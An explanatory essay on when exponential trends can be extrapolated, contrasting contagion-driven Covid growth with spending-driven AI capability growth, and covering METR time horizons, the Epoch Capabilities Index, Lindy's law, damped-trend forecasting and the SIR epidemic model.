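# When to Extrapolate an Exponential: Growth by Contagion, Growth by Spending, and Forecasts of AI

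## What an exponential trend is, and why AI was compared with Covid

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period. Money at compound interest and an epidemic in its first weeks both grow this way. Since about 2019, some measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) can do have also grown by a roughly constant factor each year, and forecasters disagree about how far to project that growth. Some compare AI today with Covid-19 in early 2020, when case numbers were still small but doubled every few days, and anyone who understood contagion could see a pandemic coming. Others answer that companies have bought AI's growth with fast-rising spending, and that it will slow when spending rises more slowly.

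### Doubling times and straight lines

The growth rate, *r*, is the proportional increase per unit of time. A quantity that starts at *x*₀ and grows at a constant rate reaches *x*₀*e*^(*rt*) after time *t*. Its doubling time is (ln 2)/*r*, or about 0.693/*r*. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recommends the "rule of 72" for mental arithmetic, by which an infection or investment that grows by *x* per cent a week doubles in roughly 72/*x* weeks.

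In March 2020 the essay *Covid-19, your community, and you* put the doubling time of known infections at three to six days. If a city has 100 cases and they double every three days, it will have 200 after three days, 400 after six and 12,800 after three weeks. The growth rate is 0.693/3, or 0.231 a day, so cases rise by about 26 per cent each day. With a doubling time of six days, the city would have only about 1,100 cases after three weeks, so a modest error in the doubling time soon becomes a very large error in the forecast.

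On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve looks flat for a long while and then shoots upward. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 takes up as much room as the step from 6,400 to 12,800. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter and bends toward the horizontal when the growth rate falls. The line doesn't show what caused the growth.

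### What the AI curves measure

Most of the dispute is about two measures. The better known is the time horizon. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced it in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

To compute it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies eight hours. The researchers timed professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the rest, then had each AI model attempt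 every task about eight times. Models fail more often as the human time rises, and for each model the researchers fitted the curve

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time for the task, β the steepness of the decline, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. It came to 2 seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. Across all the leading models it had doubled about every seven months.

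A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can do everything a person can do in two hours, because the horizon depends on the reliability required and, even more, on the kind of task. Kwa and colleagues found horizons four to six times shorter when they required 80 per cent reliability, though the doubling time hardly changed. On tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

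Equal ratios of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for the AIs hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their reanalysis did not overturn the overall trend. They point out that the calculation of the horizons does not use the models' release dates, and that the exponential growth is "entirely empirical". The growth is therefore a finding rather than an assumption of the method, but the curve does not explain what causes it.

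The other measure is a capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). A single benchmark soon stops being useful, because every leading model scores near 100 per cent. The research group Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a method borrowed from examiners, who use it to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(*C* − *D*)). Here σ is the logistic function, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The method fits *C*, *D* and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared because other models were tested on both benchmarks.

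The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI stretches the published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which does not mean that GPT-5 is "15 per cent more capable". The best models' scores have risen by about the same number of points each year, and this straight line looks less dramatic than METR's doublings. Yet Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well. Their formula gives the time horizon in minutes as exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is the capability score on the paper's original scale. For GPT-4, with a score of 1.60, it gives just under 4 minutes, close to the 4 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian cite. For GPT-5, with a score of 2.65, it gives about three hours, against METR's measurement of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on the index and an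 exponential curve in time horizon, so "AI is growing exponentially" is a claim about a particular measure.

### How Covid came into the argument

In the newsletter article *Two ways to go wrong in predicting AI*, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) described two opposite mistakes. One is to underestimate future growth. The International Energy Agency forecast for more than a decade that solar installations would level off, but they kept growing by about 25 per cent a year. Newspapers made the same mistake in January 2020 when they reassured Americans that flu was a bigger threat than Covid because far more people had it. The opposite mistake is to extrapolate a baby's early weight gain and conclude that the child will one day weigh 7.5 trillion pounds.

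Defenders of ever-larger AI models said their critics were underestimating exponential growth, as the energy agency had with solar power. The critics replied that the defenders were extrapolating a trend that would not last, as in the example of the baby. Piper sided with neither. Forecasting Covid meant using the early outbreaks to estimate how contagious the virus was and whether the world could contain it. Forecasting solar power meant studying how factories make panels and why their cost kept falling. Piper thought the measurements of general reasoning in AI were not even good enough to draw a trend line.

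Eight months later, METR's paper supplied a trend line, and the comparison with Covid grew bolder. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked on the game-playing program AlphaGo at DeepMind, published "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" on 27 September 2025. According to the trade publication PPC Land, he compared talk of an AI bubble to the weeks when politicians and journalists still treated a global pandemic as "a remote possibility", long after the trend had made it obvious. Using METR's time horizons and GDPval, an OpenAI test based on work from 44 occupations, he projected that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the projection seems to have held on that measure.

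Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, puts more weight on causes. On the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he contrasts two ways to forecast. One is to assume that the broad trends of the past century will continue and that the present is unlikely to be a special time. The other is to look for a "gears-level understanding" of what drives events. He argues that anyone who took the growth of infections seriously in January and February 2020 had to conclude that the larger trend, life going on as normal, would break. MacAskill thinks the second approach has also done better on solar power and AI, but he calls this comparison of track records informal and admits that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, do not share many of these views.

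Retellings of the analogy can easily leave out the causal mechanism behind the growth. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, an essay that credits MacAskill with the analogy, says the early Covid forecasters succeeded because they relied on exponential trends. It also concedes that the case for continued growth is less robust for AI than it was for Covid.

The comparison reached its widest audience in February 2026 through *Something big is happening in AI*, by Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing tools. Shumer (2026) asked readers to think back to February 2020 and told them that they were in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. The evidence in the version Fortune printed is largely Shumer's own working day, in which he describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and comes back to finished work. Shumer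 uses Covid mainly as a lesson about complacency and hardly discusses whether AI spreads or grows like a virus.

In *AI Is Not Covid*, a reply written for the technology show TBPN, John Coogan objected that Covid cases had followed a logistic curve from the start, not an exponential one. A logistic curve is an S-shape that starts out almost exponential and flattens toward a ceiling, which Covid cases had because there are only eight billion people to infect. Coogan expects AI's effect on society to feel like a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust.

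The mathematics is right, but it weakens the comparison less than it seems to. On a logistic curve with ceiling *K*, the growth rate is *r*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *x* is the current size and *r* is the growth rate when *x* is very small. When 100,000 people out of eight billion have caught a virus, the ceiling has cut the growth rate by about one part in 80,000. Treating the epidemic as exponential at that point would have caused negligible error for weeks. Coogan's own figures also leave AI far more room to grow than Covid had, since the energy AI uses could increase by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup> before it reached the output of the sun.

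A forecaster needs to know how high the ceiling is, but the early part of a curve does not reveal it. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to time horizons. It has seen no slowdown, and with data from only the early part of an S-curve, tiny differences produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The way Covid spread set a clear upper limit, since a virus cannot infect more people than there are. But Piper notes that outbreaks usually levelled off well below that limit, because people changed their behaviour when hospitals filled up. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve) therefore asks those who predict a plateau for their model of AI's growth, including how fast data centres will expand and methods improve. Those who predict continued growth need such a model too.

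### Known causes and growth that feeds itself

An appeal to Covid conflates two questions: whether anyone knows what causes the growth, and whether the growth feeds itself or needs something from outside to keep it going. Early in an epidemic, both answers favour the forecaster, because the cause is known to be contagion and every new case is a source of further cases. Explaining what causes AI's growth does not by itself show that the growth will continue as an epidemic's does.

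Suppose two savers each begin with 1,000 dollars. The first leaves the money in an account that pays 6 per cent interest a year, so the balance grows to 1,060 dollars, then 1,123.60, then 1,191.02, and doubles in about twelve years. The second has an account that pays no interest, but deposits 60 dollars in the first year, 63.60 in the second and 67.42 in the third. The two balances are identical, so fitting a curve to them can't show which account is which. We know what causes the growth in each account, but the causes are different. The first account shows self-reproducing growth, in which what has already accumulated produces the next increase. The second shows spending-driven growth, which continues only while the money put in each year keeps rising. If the second saver fixes the deposit at 67.42 dollars a year, the balance still goes up, but in a straight line, and its growth rate falls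 every year.

| | Cause known? | Does the growth feed itself? | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early epidemic | Yes, contagion | Yes, infected people infect others | Fewer people left to infect, or more cautious behaviour |
| Savings account left alone | Yes, the interest rate | Yes, interest earns interest | A lower rate, or withdrawals |
| State road-building programme with a budget that rises 20 per cent a year | Yes, the budget | No, finished roads do not lay new ones | A budget that stops rising |
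| Unexplained trend | No | Unknown | Unknown |

The Covid comparison tends to leave out cases like the road programme, where the mechanism behind the growth is spending. An official who has read the ten-year budget can make a mechanism-based forecast, one that rests on a known process and not only on the past pattern, and may make it with more confidence than an epidemiologist in the first weeks of an outbreak. The official can also see from the budget when the growth is due to stop. The boundary between growth by spending and growth by contagion can shift. If tolls from finished roads paid for the next ones, the programme would begin to drive its own growth, as an outbreak does.

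MacAskill's case for AI involves both kinds of growth. In the interview containing the Covid comparison, MacAskill argues that progress should be unusually fast over the next five to ten years because investment is rising so steeply, taking AI from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one. MacAskill calls this "a one-time change", and in this respect AI is much more like the road programme than the virus. But MacAskill also expects AI to take over AI research, after which each improvement would help produce the next.

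Ho and colleagues cite the same two possibilities as reasons to distrust their own extrapolation, in which the time horizon reaches about 17 weeks by October 2028. Growth in compute, the amount of calculation used to train, test or run AI models, might slow, and growth in capability would slow with it. Or AI systems might speed up the research that improves them, and the time horizon would then grow faster than the extrapolation shows.

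## When past growth is a reason to expect more

Set out in full, the argument for extrapolating an exponential trend has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The quantity has grown exponentially.
2. A certain process caused that growth.
3. The conditions that process needs will last through the forecast period.
4. So the quantity will go on growing exponentially.

Past growth is a reason to expect more only if the process multiplies the quantity by about the same factor whenever its conditions hold. People who extrapolate from a chart usually state that the quantity has grown and leave out this assumption. Bacteria in warm broth come close to meeting it. Each cell divides every half hour or so, whether the flask holds a thousand cells or a million, and a biologist who knows how much food remains can work out roughly how many doublings are left.

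### One past, several futures

Measurements can show that a quantity has grown exponentially, but not what it will do next, because any run of data fits more than one continuation. For example, if you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, two points divide the disc into 2 regions, three into 4, four into 8 and five into 16. Someone who had only these numbers would forecast 32 regions for six points, but six give at most 31, and seven at most 57. The actual rule is that the disc starts as one region and gains one for each line and one for each point where two lines cross inside it. Six points give 15 lines and at most 15 crossings, for a total of 31 regions.

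The philosopher Nelson Goodman generalized this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that emeralds not examined by that date are blue. Goodman proposed preferring terms that people have long used in successful predictions, which he called "entrenched". This rules out grue, as well as a growth curve drawn to stop in March 2028 for no reason. It does not help anyone choose between an exponential curve and a logistic one, since scientists have used both successfully for well over a century.

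### Trends depend on conditions

A forecaster has to know something about the cause of a trend to choose between its possible continuations. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, explained why in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes at length. Popper was attacking the idea that history obeys laws of development. He distinguished a law, which holds wherever its conditions hold and which scientists can test on new cases, from a trend, which is a fact about one stretch of history.

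For Popper, explaining an event means deducing it from laws together with "initial conditions", the particular facts of the case. A thread snaps because threads of that kind can carry only one pound (a law) and somebody has hung two pounds on it (a condition). Trends can be explained in the same way, but their persistence then "depends on the persistence of certain specific initial conditions". Popper's example is Marx's trend towards the accumulation of means of production, which should not be expected to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He thought Marx and Mill were wrong to treat trends as unconditional. He recommended trying to imagine the conditions under which a trend would disappear, and accused his opponents of being unable to do so.

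Popper also doubted that anyone could find a law by watching a process that happens only once. However carefully you observe a single caterpillar, you will not foresee the butterfly. The development of AI is also happening only once, but parts of it repeat. Companies train many models and build many data centres, so researchers can use newer models to test an earlier claim about how models respond to more compute. They have no such test for the claim that the whole sequence will continue.

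Conditions can also change because people respond to the trend or to a policy based on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in 1976 about the models governments used to plan economic policy. For years unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and some policymakers concluded that they could raise employment by accepting higher inflation. But the pattern depended on workers and firms not expecting the inflation. Once they expected it, they factored it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. Lucas concluded that a relation fitted to past data may fail when policy changes, because it reflects decisions people made under the old policy. He wanted economists to model how people make those decisions.

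Lucas's criticism also applies to the growth of AI spending, which depends on investors' expectations. A rise in interest rates or a new law could change those expectations. How much a model improves with extra compute is a more robust relation, because it does not depend on anyone's expectations. A single curve fitted to AI capability over time combines both relations, so it is also vulnerable to changes in what investors expect. Lucas's criticism does not imply that growth will slow, because a change of policy could also speed it up.

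The physicist David Deutsch objects more bluntly. In a TED talk, he called "explanationless theories" a greater obstacle to science than untestable ones. He said that if someone predicts that a statistical trend will continue but gives no "hard-to-vary account" of its cause, "you're being told a wizard did it". An account is hard to vary when changing its details would spoil the explanation. The Greeks attributed winter to the goddess Demeter's grief, but a different goddess with a different grievance would have explained it just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis can't be swapped for another cause in this way, because it implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

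"AI is on an exponential" fails Deutsch's test, and so does a bare "all exponentials flatten".

### The case for extrapolating without a cause

People have often been able to predict things before they could explain them. More than two thousand years before Newton explained the orbits, Babylonian astronomers used a cycle of about eighteen years in their records to predict when eclipses might occur. But they had seen that cycle repeat many times, whereas AI's growth has happened only once.

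A long run of growth is some evidence about its causes, even when nobody can name them. The time-horizon trend has continued since 2019 through a pandemic, a chip shortage and large changes in how companies train their models, so it probably does not depend on any one training method. But spending on AI rose throughout those years, so the trend's length is no evidence that it could continue if spending stopped rising.

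There is also a practical argument for extrapolating. A government deciding this year how many power lines to build for 2032 has to assume something about AI's growth, and assuming that the trend will continue is often less arbitrary than picking a date for it to change. Forecasters who picked a date have often been wrong, as the International Energy Agency was about solar power. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), the economist Samuel Hammond attributes such mistakes to "exponential blindness". He compares ChatGPT's release in 2022 to the moment before a tsunami when the sea draws back and most people on the beach carry on as before. The comparison supports extrapolation less well than it seems to, because only people who know how tsunamis work would recognize the receding sea as a warning.

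### Lindy's law and the Berlin Wall

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed a default for how far ahead to extrapolate a trend without knowing its cause. He agrees that it is best to understand the process behind the trend, but under "true ignorance" he falls back on Lindy's law, the rule that a process will, on average, continue for about as long as it already has.

Alexander asks readers to imagine a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should not expect it to erupt within the hour, because the visitor would have to have arrived, by chance, at the very end of a very long cycle. If the geyser instead last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

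The argument behind this comes from J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton. As he recalls in *A grim reckoning* (1997), he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The date of his holiday had nothing to do with the wall's history, so he gave himself a 50 per cent chance of having come during the middle half of its life. If a quarter of that life was over, the wall would last another 24 years, three times its age. If three quarters was over, it would last another two years and eight months. Gott told a friend there was an even chance that the wall's remaining life lay between those limits, and it came down twenty years later. He published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and applied it to the survival of the human species. The method extends Copernicus's claim that the Earth has no special place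 by assuming that the observer has no special time either.

The calculation is short. Suppose a trend has lasted *a* years when somebody looks at it, and that the moment of looking is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's whole life. The trend will last at least *b* more years only if the part already past is no more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the whole, so

*P*(at least *b* more years) = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

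Alexander dates AI's present era of growth from 2019, so *a* is 7. The chance of at least two more years of growth is then 7/9, and the chance of less than two is 2/9, or 22 per cent. The chance of at least seven more is one half.

Those figures treat seven years as the median, the point that the trend is as likely to pass as not. Lindy's law, with its "on average", can also refer to the mean, and the numbers then change a good deal. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, defines the law by the mean: the expected remaining life is a constant *c* times the present age. It follows that the chance of at least *b* more years is *a*/(*a* + *b*) raised to the power 1 + 1/*c*. If the mean remaining life equals the age, *c* is 1 and the power is 2. The chance that AI's growth lasts less than two more years is then 1 − (7/9)²,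 or 40 per cent, and the median falls from seven years to just under three. (In Gott's version the mean is infinite, because of the small chance of extremely long lives.)

The starting date matters as much. Alexander also mentions GPT-1, which he dates to 2017. Counting from then gives nine years of growth and a 2/11, or 18 per cent, chance of a break within two years. Someone who thinks the present trend began only two years ago would get 50 per cent from the same formula.

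Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a similar rule of thumb: project a trend about as far forward as it reaches back. Gott's formula gives a trend an even chance of lasting that long. The rule still allows forecasts of very large growth. A quantity that doubles every seven months doubles twelve times in seven years, growing by a factor of 4,096. A time horizon of 16 hours would grow to about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time human work.

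### Objections to using age alone

Critics of Lindy's law have pointed to share prices. If trends usually continued for as long as they had already lasted, an investor could beat the market by buying the hundred shares that had risen most over the past three years and holding them for three more, but this does not work. Defenders of the law answer that rising shares tend to keep outperforming for a while before the advantage fades. This is true over periods of months, but it doesn't support a rule that trends last as long again. A better answer is that share prices are unusual, because traders who expect a share to rise buy it at once, and their buying brings the expected rise forward. People who expect AI to improve can't bring the improvement forward in this way.

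Another objection is that the forecast depends on an arbitrary choice of when to make it. Someone who applies the law after a play's opening night will predict a run of two nights, and if they apply it again every night, they will still predict on closing night that the play is only halfway through its run. But the law gives odds, and does not imply that every night is the midpoint. Over a run of 100 nights, the median forecast is too short in the first half and too long in the second, so it errs about equally often in each direction.

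That defence works only if people ask at random moments, and Gott accepts this condition. He would not use his formula at a wedding, because guests are there to see the marriage begin. People don't ask about AI's growth at random moments either. They began to plot time horizons once models were good enough to attract attention, and they ask whether growth is ending whenever a new model disappoints.

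Another objection uses the example of a driver who has gone 100 metres and has a wall 10 metres ahead. Gott's formula, applied to the distance already covered, gives a 91 per cent chance of driving at least another 10 metres. Alexander's defenders reply that the law applies only to people who know nothing beyond the distance covered, and this driver can see the wall.

The physicist Carlton Caves had made the same point against Gott years earlier. In an example from his *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and wakes to find that it has run for 20. Gott's formula gives a two-thirds chance of at least ten more minutes, but the prisoner knows that exactly ten remain.

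Caves also offered to bet Gott on the formula. In December 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Six were over ten years old, and for each of these he offered a bet of $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's formula gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age. Gott declined, maintaining that the formula applied to a dog picked at random from all 24, not to the oldest. Caves reports in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that all six were dead by the middle of 2008 and that he would have won every bet.

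Caves argues that Gott confuses a claim about a whole group with a claim about one member whose age is known. In a large group of dogs of all ages, about half are in the first half of their lives. It does not follow that a particular twelve-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24, because once the age is known, the odds depend on how long dogs live. Gott's formula gives the right odds only if, before learning the age, the forecaster assigns each possible total duration *T* a probability density proportional to 1/*T*², which amounts to having no idea whether such things last for days or for millennia. Caves therefore accepts the formula only where nobody can identify any relevant time scale.

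Gott's published successes do not remove the difficulty, because his ranges are so wide. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott reports on the 313 heads of state and government in power on one day in May 1993. His 95 per cent range for how much longer each would stay in power had been right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. But that range runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it, which for a seven-year-old trend means from about nine weeks to 273 years. Caves remarks in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that anyone could write down so wide a range without analysis and be right as often.

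Whether things become more durable with age is partly an empirical question, and the answer varies. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) measured how long entries in databases of facts last before new ones replace them. In all six groups of Wikipedia facts, and in nine of ten groups of clinical records, the older an entry was, the less likely it was to be replaced soon, in line with Lindy's law. The exception was chemotherapy drugs. Doctors give these on a fixed schedule, so a drug that a patient has been taking for a long time is probably near the end of its course.

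AI has time scales that forecasters can identify, such as the years it takes to build a data centre or bring a new chip into production. Alexander himself reports that forecasters who study the dynamics in detail think companies can keep scaling up at the present rate for "another few years", after which progress may depend on AI improving itself. That is shorter than the seven years he estimates by assuming no knowledge of those dynamics. His default is reasonable for somebody who distrusts all models of the dynamics, but it doesn't justify that distrust.

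### The record of damped trends

Forecasting researchers have tested extrapolation on thousands of series, and their best-known remedy for its errors is to let the trend fade. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added one number, φ, to a standard method that projects a straight line. If *S* is the present level and *T* the present increase per period, their forecast for *m* periods ahead is

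*S* + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*m*)*T*.

When φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line. When φ is between 0 and 1, each increase is smaller than the one before and the forecast levels off. When φ is above 1, the trend is exponential, which they called "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting.

They tried the method on 1,001 series, mostly of sales, economic statistics and population. For each series they hid the latest figures, fitted φ to the earlier ones and compared the forecasts with the hidden figures. One period ahead, damping made little difference, with an average error of 8.3 per cent against 8.7 for straight lines. Eighteen periods ahead, the average error was 21.7 per cent with damping and 24.8 for straight lines. Most of the gain came from erratic quarterly and monthly data. The yearly series in a subset of 111 mostly had strong trends. The fitting procedure damped only about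 a fifth of them, and accuracy was about the same as without damping.

Later tests have mostly favoured the method. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) reports that fitting it to 3,003 series produced some damping in 84 per cent of them and left the trend at full strength in only about 12 per cent. Gardner calls the damped trend the most accurate extrapolation method on average, but concedes that it may forecast too little growth where the trend is strong. He also cites Stephen Schnaars's review of thirty years of forecasts for new technologies and markets. Most of those forecasts were too high, and the worst errors came from projecting accelerating growth.

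Armstrong, Green and Graefe recommend caution as a general principle. In *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, they advise keeping forecasts close to everything known about the past and present. All 150 relevant experimental comparisons they found favoured their guidelines. In *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015), they estimate that breaking the rule once raises the error by 44 per cent. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) reply in *Is there a golden rule?* with two cases in which following the guidelines made forecasts worse, and argue that the right method depends on the situation.

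One of Armstrong and colleagues' guidelines bears directly on Kokotajlo's rule. When a forecast covers a longer period than the data, they recommend damping the trend towards zero or averaging it with similar series. Gardner finds this too cautious. He forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, and mergers and policy changes often leave him with little relevant history but "strong reasons to expect growth". Those reasons come from what he knows about airlines, and he could not have got them from the curve.

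For AI, the choice of φ matters more than the general advice to be cautious. Suppose a forecaster damps the logarithm of the time horizon, with φ at 0.9 for each seven-month doubling period. After nine periods, a little over five years, the forecast time horizon has grown by a factor of 512 without damping and about 46 with it. The damped forecast approaches a factor of 512 only in the very long run. Fitting φ to a smooth, strong trend like AI's would probably give a value close to 1, and so very little damping. A forecaster who wants more damping needs a reason other than the fit.

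The lesson for AI is also limited because the test series were mainly ordinary business and economic data, and the yearly forecasts in the 1985 study went only six years ahead. The results are a good reason to distrust erratic trends, but they are much less helpful for judging a strong trend whose cause may be about to change.

### Knowing when to expect the end

Gott's own forecast of how long Bill Clinton would stay in office shows how much a forecaster gains from knowing the cause. On 27 May 1993 Clinton had been president for 127 days. From that fact alone, Gott calculated with 95 per cent confidence that he would stay in office for between 3 and 4,953 more days. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Gott then added the constitutional rules, including the two-term limit, and the odds of re-election, death and resignation, and got a range of 226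 to 2,796 days. Clinton left after 2,795 more days. The two-term limit set the upper end of the final range, and Gott could not have inferred it from how long Clinton had already served.

Growth can have similar limits, and they need not be physical. The airspeed record climbed for decades as jets replaced propellers. Astral Codex Ten argues that a good engineer could have worked out that the last type of engine would reach its limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and that a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay to develop a faster one. The record then stood because there was neither a faster engine nor the money to develop one. A chart of earlier records would not have shown that either limit was coming.

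A forecaster who knows the mechanism can monitor the conditions that growth depends on. The biologist can measure the food left in the flask while the bacteria are still doubling. Someone who has only the trend must wait for the curve to bend, and then for enough further measurements to be sure the bend is not noise.

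## How epidemics grow, and how well their growth was forecast

Epidemiologists can model an outbreak roughly as the biologist models a flask of bacteria, because they know what produces each new case. Their basic tool is the SIR model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. It divides a population of *N* people into *S* who are susceptible to the disease, *I* who are infected and can pass it on, and *R* who have recovered and are immune.

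### The SIR model

Suppose an infected person would infect β people a day if everybody they met were susceptible. Only a share *S*/*N* of the population is, so all the infected people together cause β*SI*/*N* new infections a day. Meanwhile a fraction γ of them recover each day, which means that an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The number of infected people therefore changes at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − γ*I*.

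At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and the right-hand side is about (β − γ)*I*. The increase is proportional to the number already infected. This self-reproducing growth is exponential, with growth rate *r* = β − γ. Over an infection lasting 1/γ days, each infected person infects β/γ others. This number is called the reproduction number, written *R*₀ for a population with no immunity, and the epidemic grows if it is above one.

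If β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 per day, an infected person infects somebody every two days and recovers after five, so the reproduction number is 2.5. The growth rate is 0.3 a day, and the doubling time is 0.693/0.3, or 2.3 days. If ten people in a city of a million are infected today, nearly 10,000 will be infected in 23 days. Even then, more than 98 per cent of the city will still be susceptible, and the growth rate will have fallen only from 0.30 to 0.29.

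The slowdown comes soon afterwards. The number of infected people stops rising when β*S*/*N* equals γ, which happens when 40 per cent of the city is still susceptible. In this example that is around day 40, with about 23 per cent of the city infected at once. Those people go on to infect others, though fewer than one each, so the epidemic passes well beyond the 60 per cent who have caught the disease by the peak. To find the final share, *z*, divide the equation for *S* by the equation for *R* and integrate. This gives

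1 − *z* = *e*^(−2.5*z*),

which has the solution *z* ≈ 0.89. If nobody changes their behaviour, about 89 per cent of the city will have had the disease by the end.

### What the mechanism adds to the curve

Early case counts are enough to estimate the growth rate but not the reproduction number. A second disease with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.1 would also grow at 0.3 a day, so its curve would look the same for the first few weeks. But people would stay infectious for ten days instead of five, the reproduction number would be 4, and the disease would eventually reach 98 per cent of the city. Epidemiologists can trace contacts and measure how long patients stay infectious, which lets them tell the two diseases apart before the curves separate and estimate the ceiling from evidence other than the curve.

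They can also work out what would stop the growth. If people in the first city halve their contacts, β falls to 0.25, the growth rate drops from 0.3 to 0.05, and the doubling time lengthens from 2.3 days to 14. If they cut contacts by 70 per cent, the growth rate becomes negative and the number of infected people halves every 14 days. In the second city, where the original curve is identical, halving contacts leaves the disease doubling every week, so the two cities may need quite different policies.

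Kucharski used the same reasoning when the Alpha variant of Covid was spreading in Britain. He warned that a variant 50 per cent more transmissible would soon kill more people than one 50 per cent more deadly. If each case causes 1.1 others every six days, new cases grow by a factor of 1.6 after five rounds of infection, or a month. If each case causes 1.65 others, they grow by a factor of 12. The more transmissible variant is then causing more than seven times as many infections, and later deaths, as the original, while the deadlier variant causes only 1.5 times as many deaths.

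### The first estimates for Wuhan

In January 2020 epidemiologists had equations for the growth of an epidemic but did not yet have the values for the new coronavirus. *Early Transmission Dynamics in Wuhan, China, of Novel Coronavirus–Infected Pneumonia*, published by Li, Guan and colleagues on 29 January, estimated from the first 425 confirmed cases that the epidemic had been doubling every 7.4 days, with a reproduction number of 2.2.

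A team in Hong Kong estimated how many people in Wuhan were infected from the number of people flying out of the city and the number of infected travellers found outside China. At a press conference on 27 January 2020, Leung and Wu presented *Real-time nowcast and forecast on the extent of the Wuhan CoV outbreak*, which estimated that about 43,590 people in Wuhan had caught the virus by the 25th and that the number was doubling every 6.2 days. Four days later, Wu, Leung and Leung published a paper in *The Lancet* that put infections by the same date at 75,815 and the doubling time at 6.4 days, as reported in *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence*. The team had raised its estimate of infections by 74 per cent but hardly changed its estimate of the doubling time.

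The larger error was in the speed of growth. *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2* (Sanche, Lin and colleagues, 2020) estimates from mobile-phone data that between 40,000 and 140,000 people a day left Wuhan for other provinces before the city's lockdown on 23 January. It then estimates that infections in Wuhan must have grown at a rate of 0.29 a day, doubling every 2.4 days, for the first infected travellers to reach 26 provinces when they did. A second method gave 0.30 a day, using daily counts of new cases that other provinces found in people who had recently been in Hubei, the province around Wuhan. Death counts in Hubei, which depend less on how many people are tested, had grown at a rate of 0.22 to 0.27 a day.

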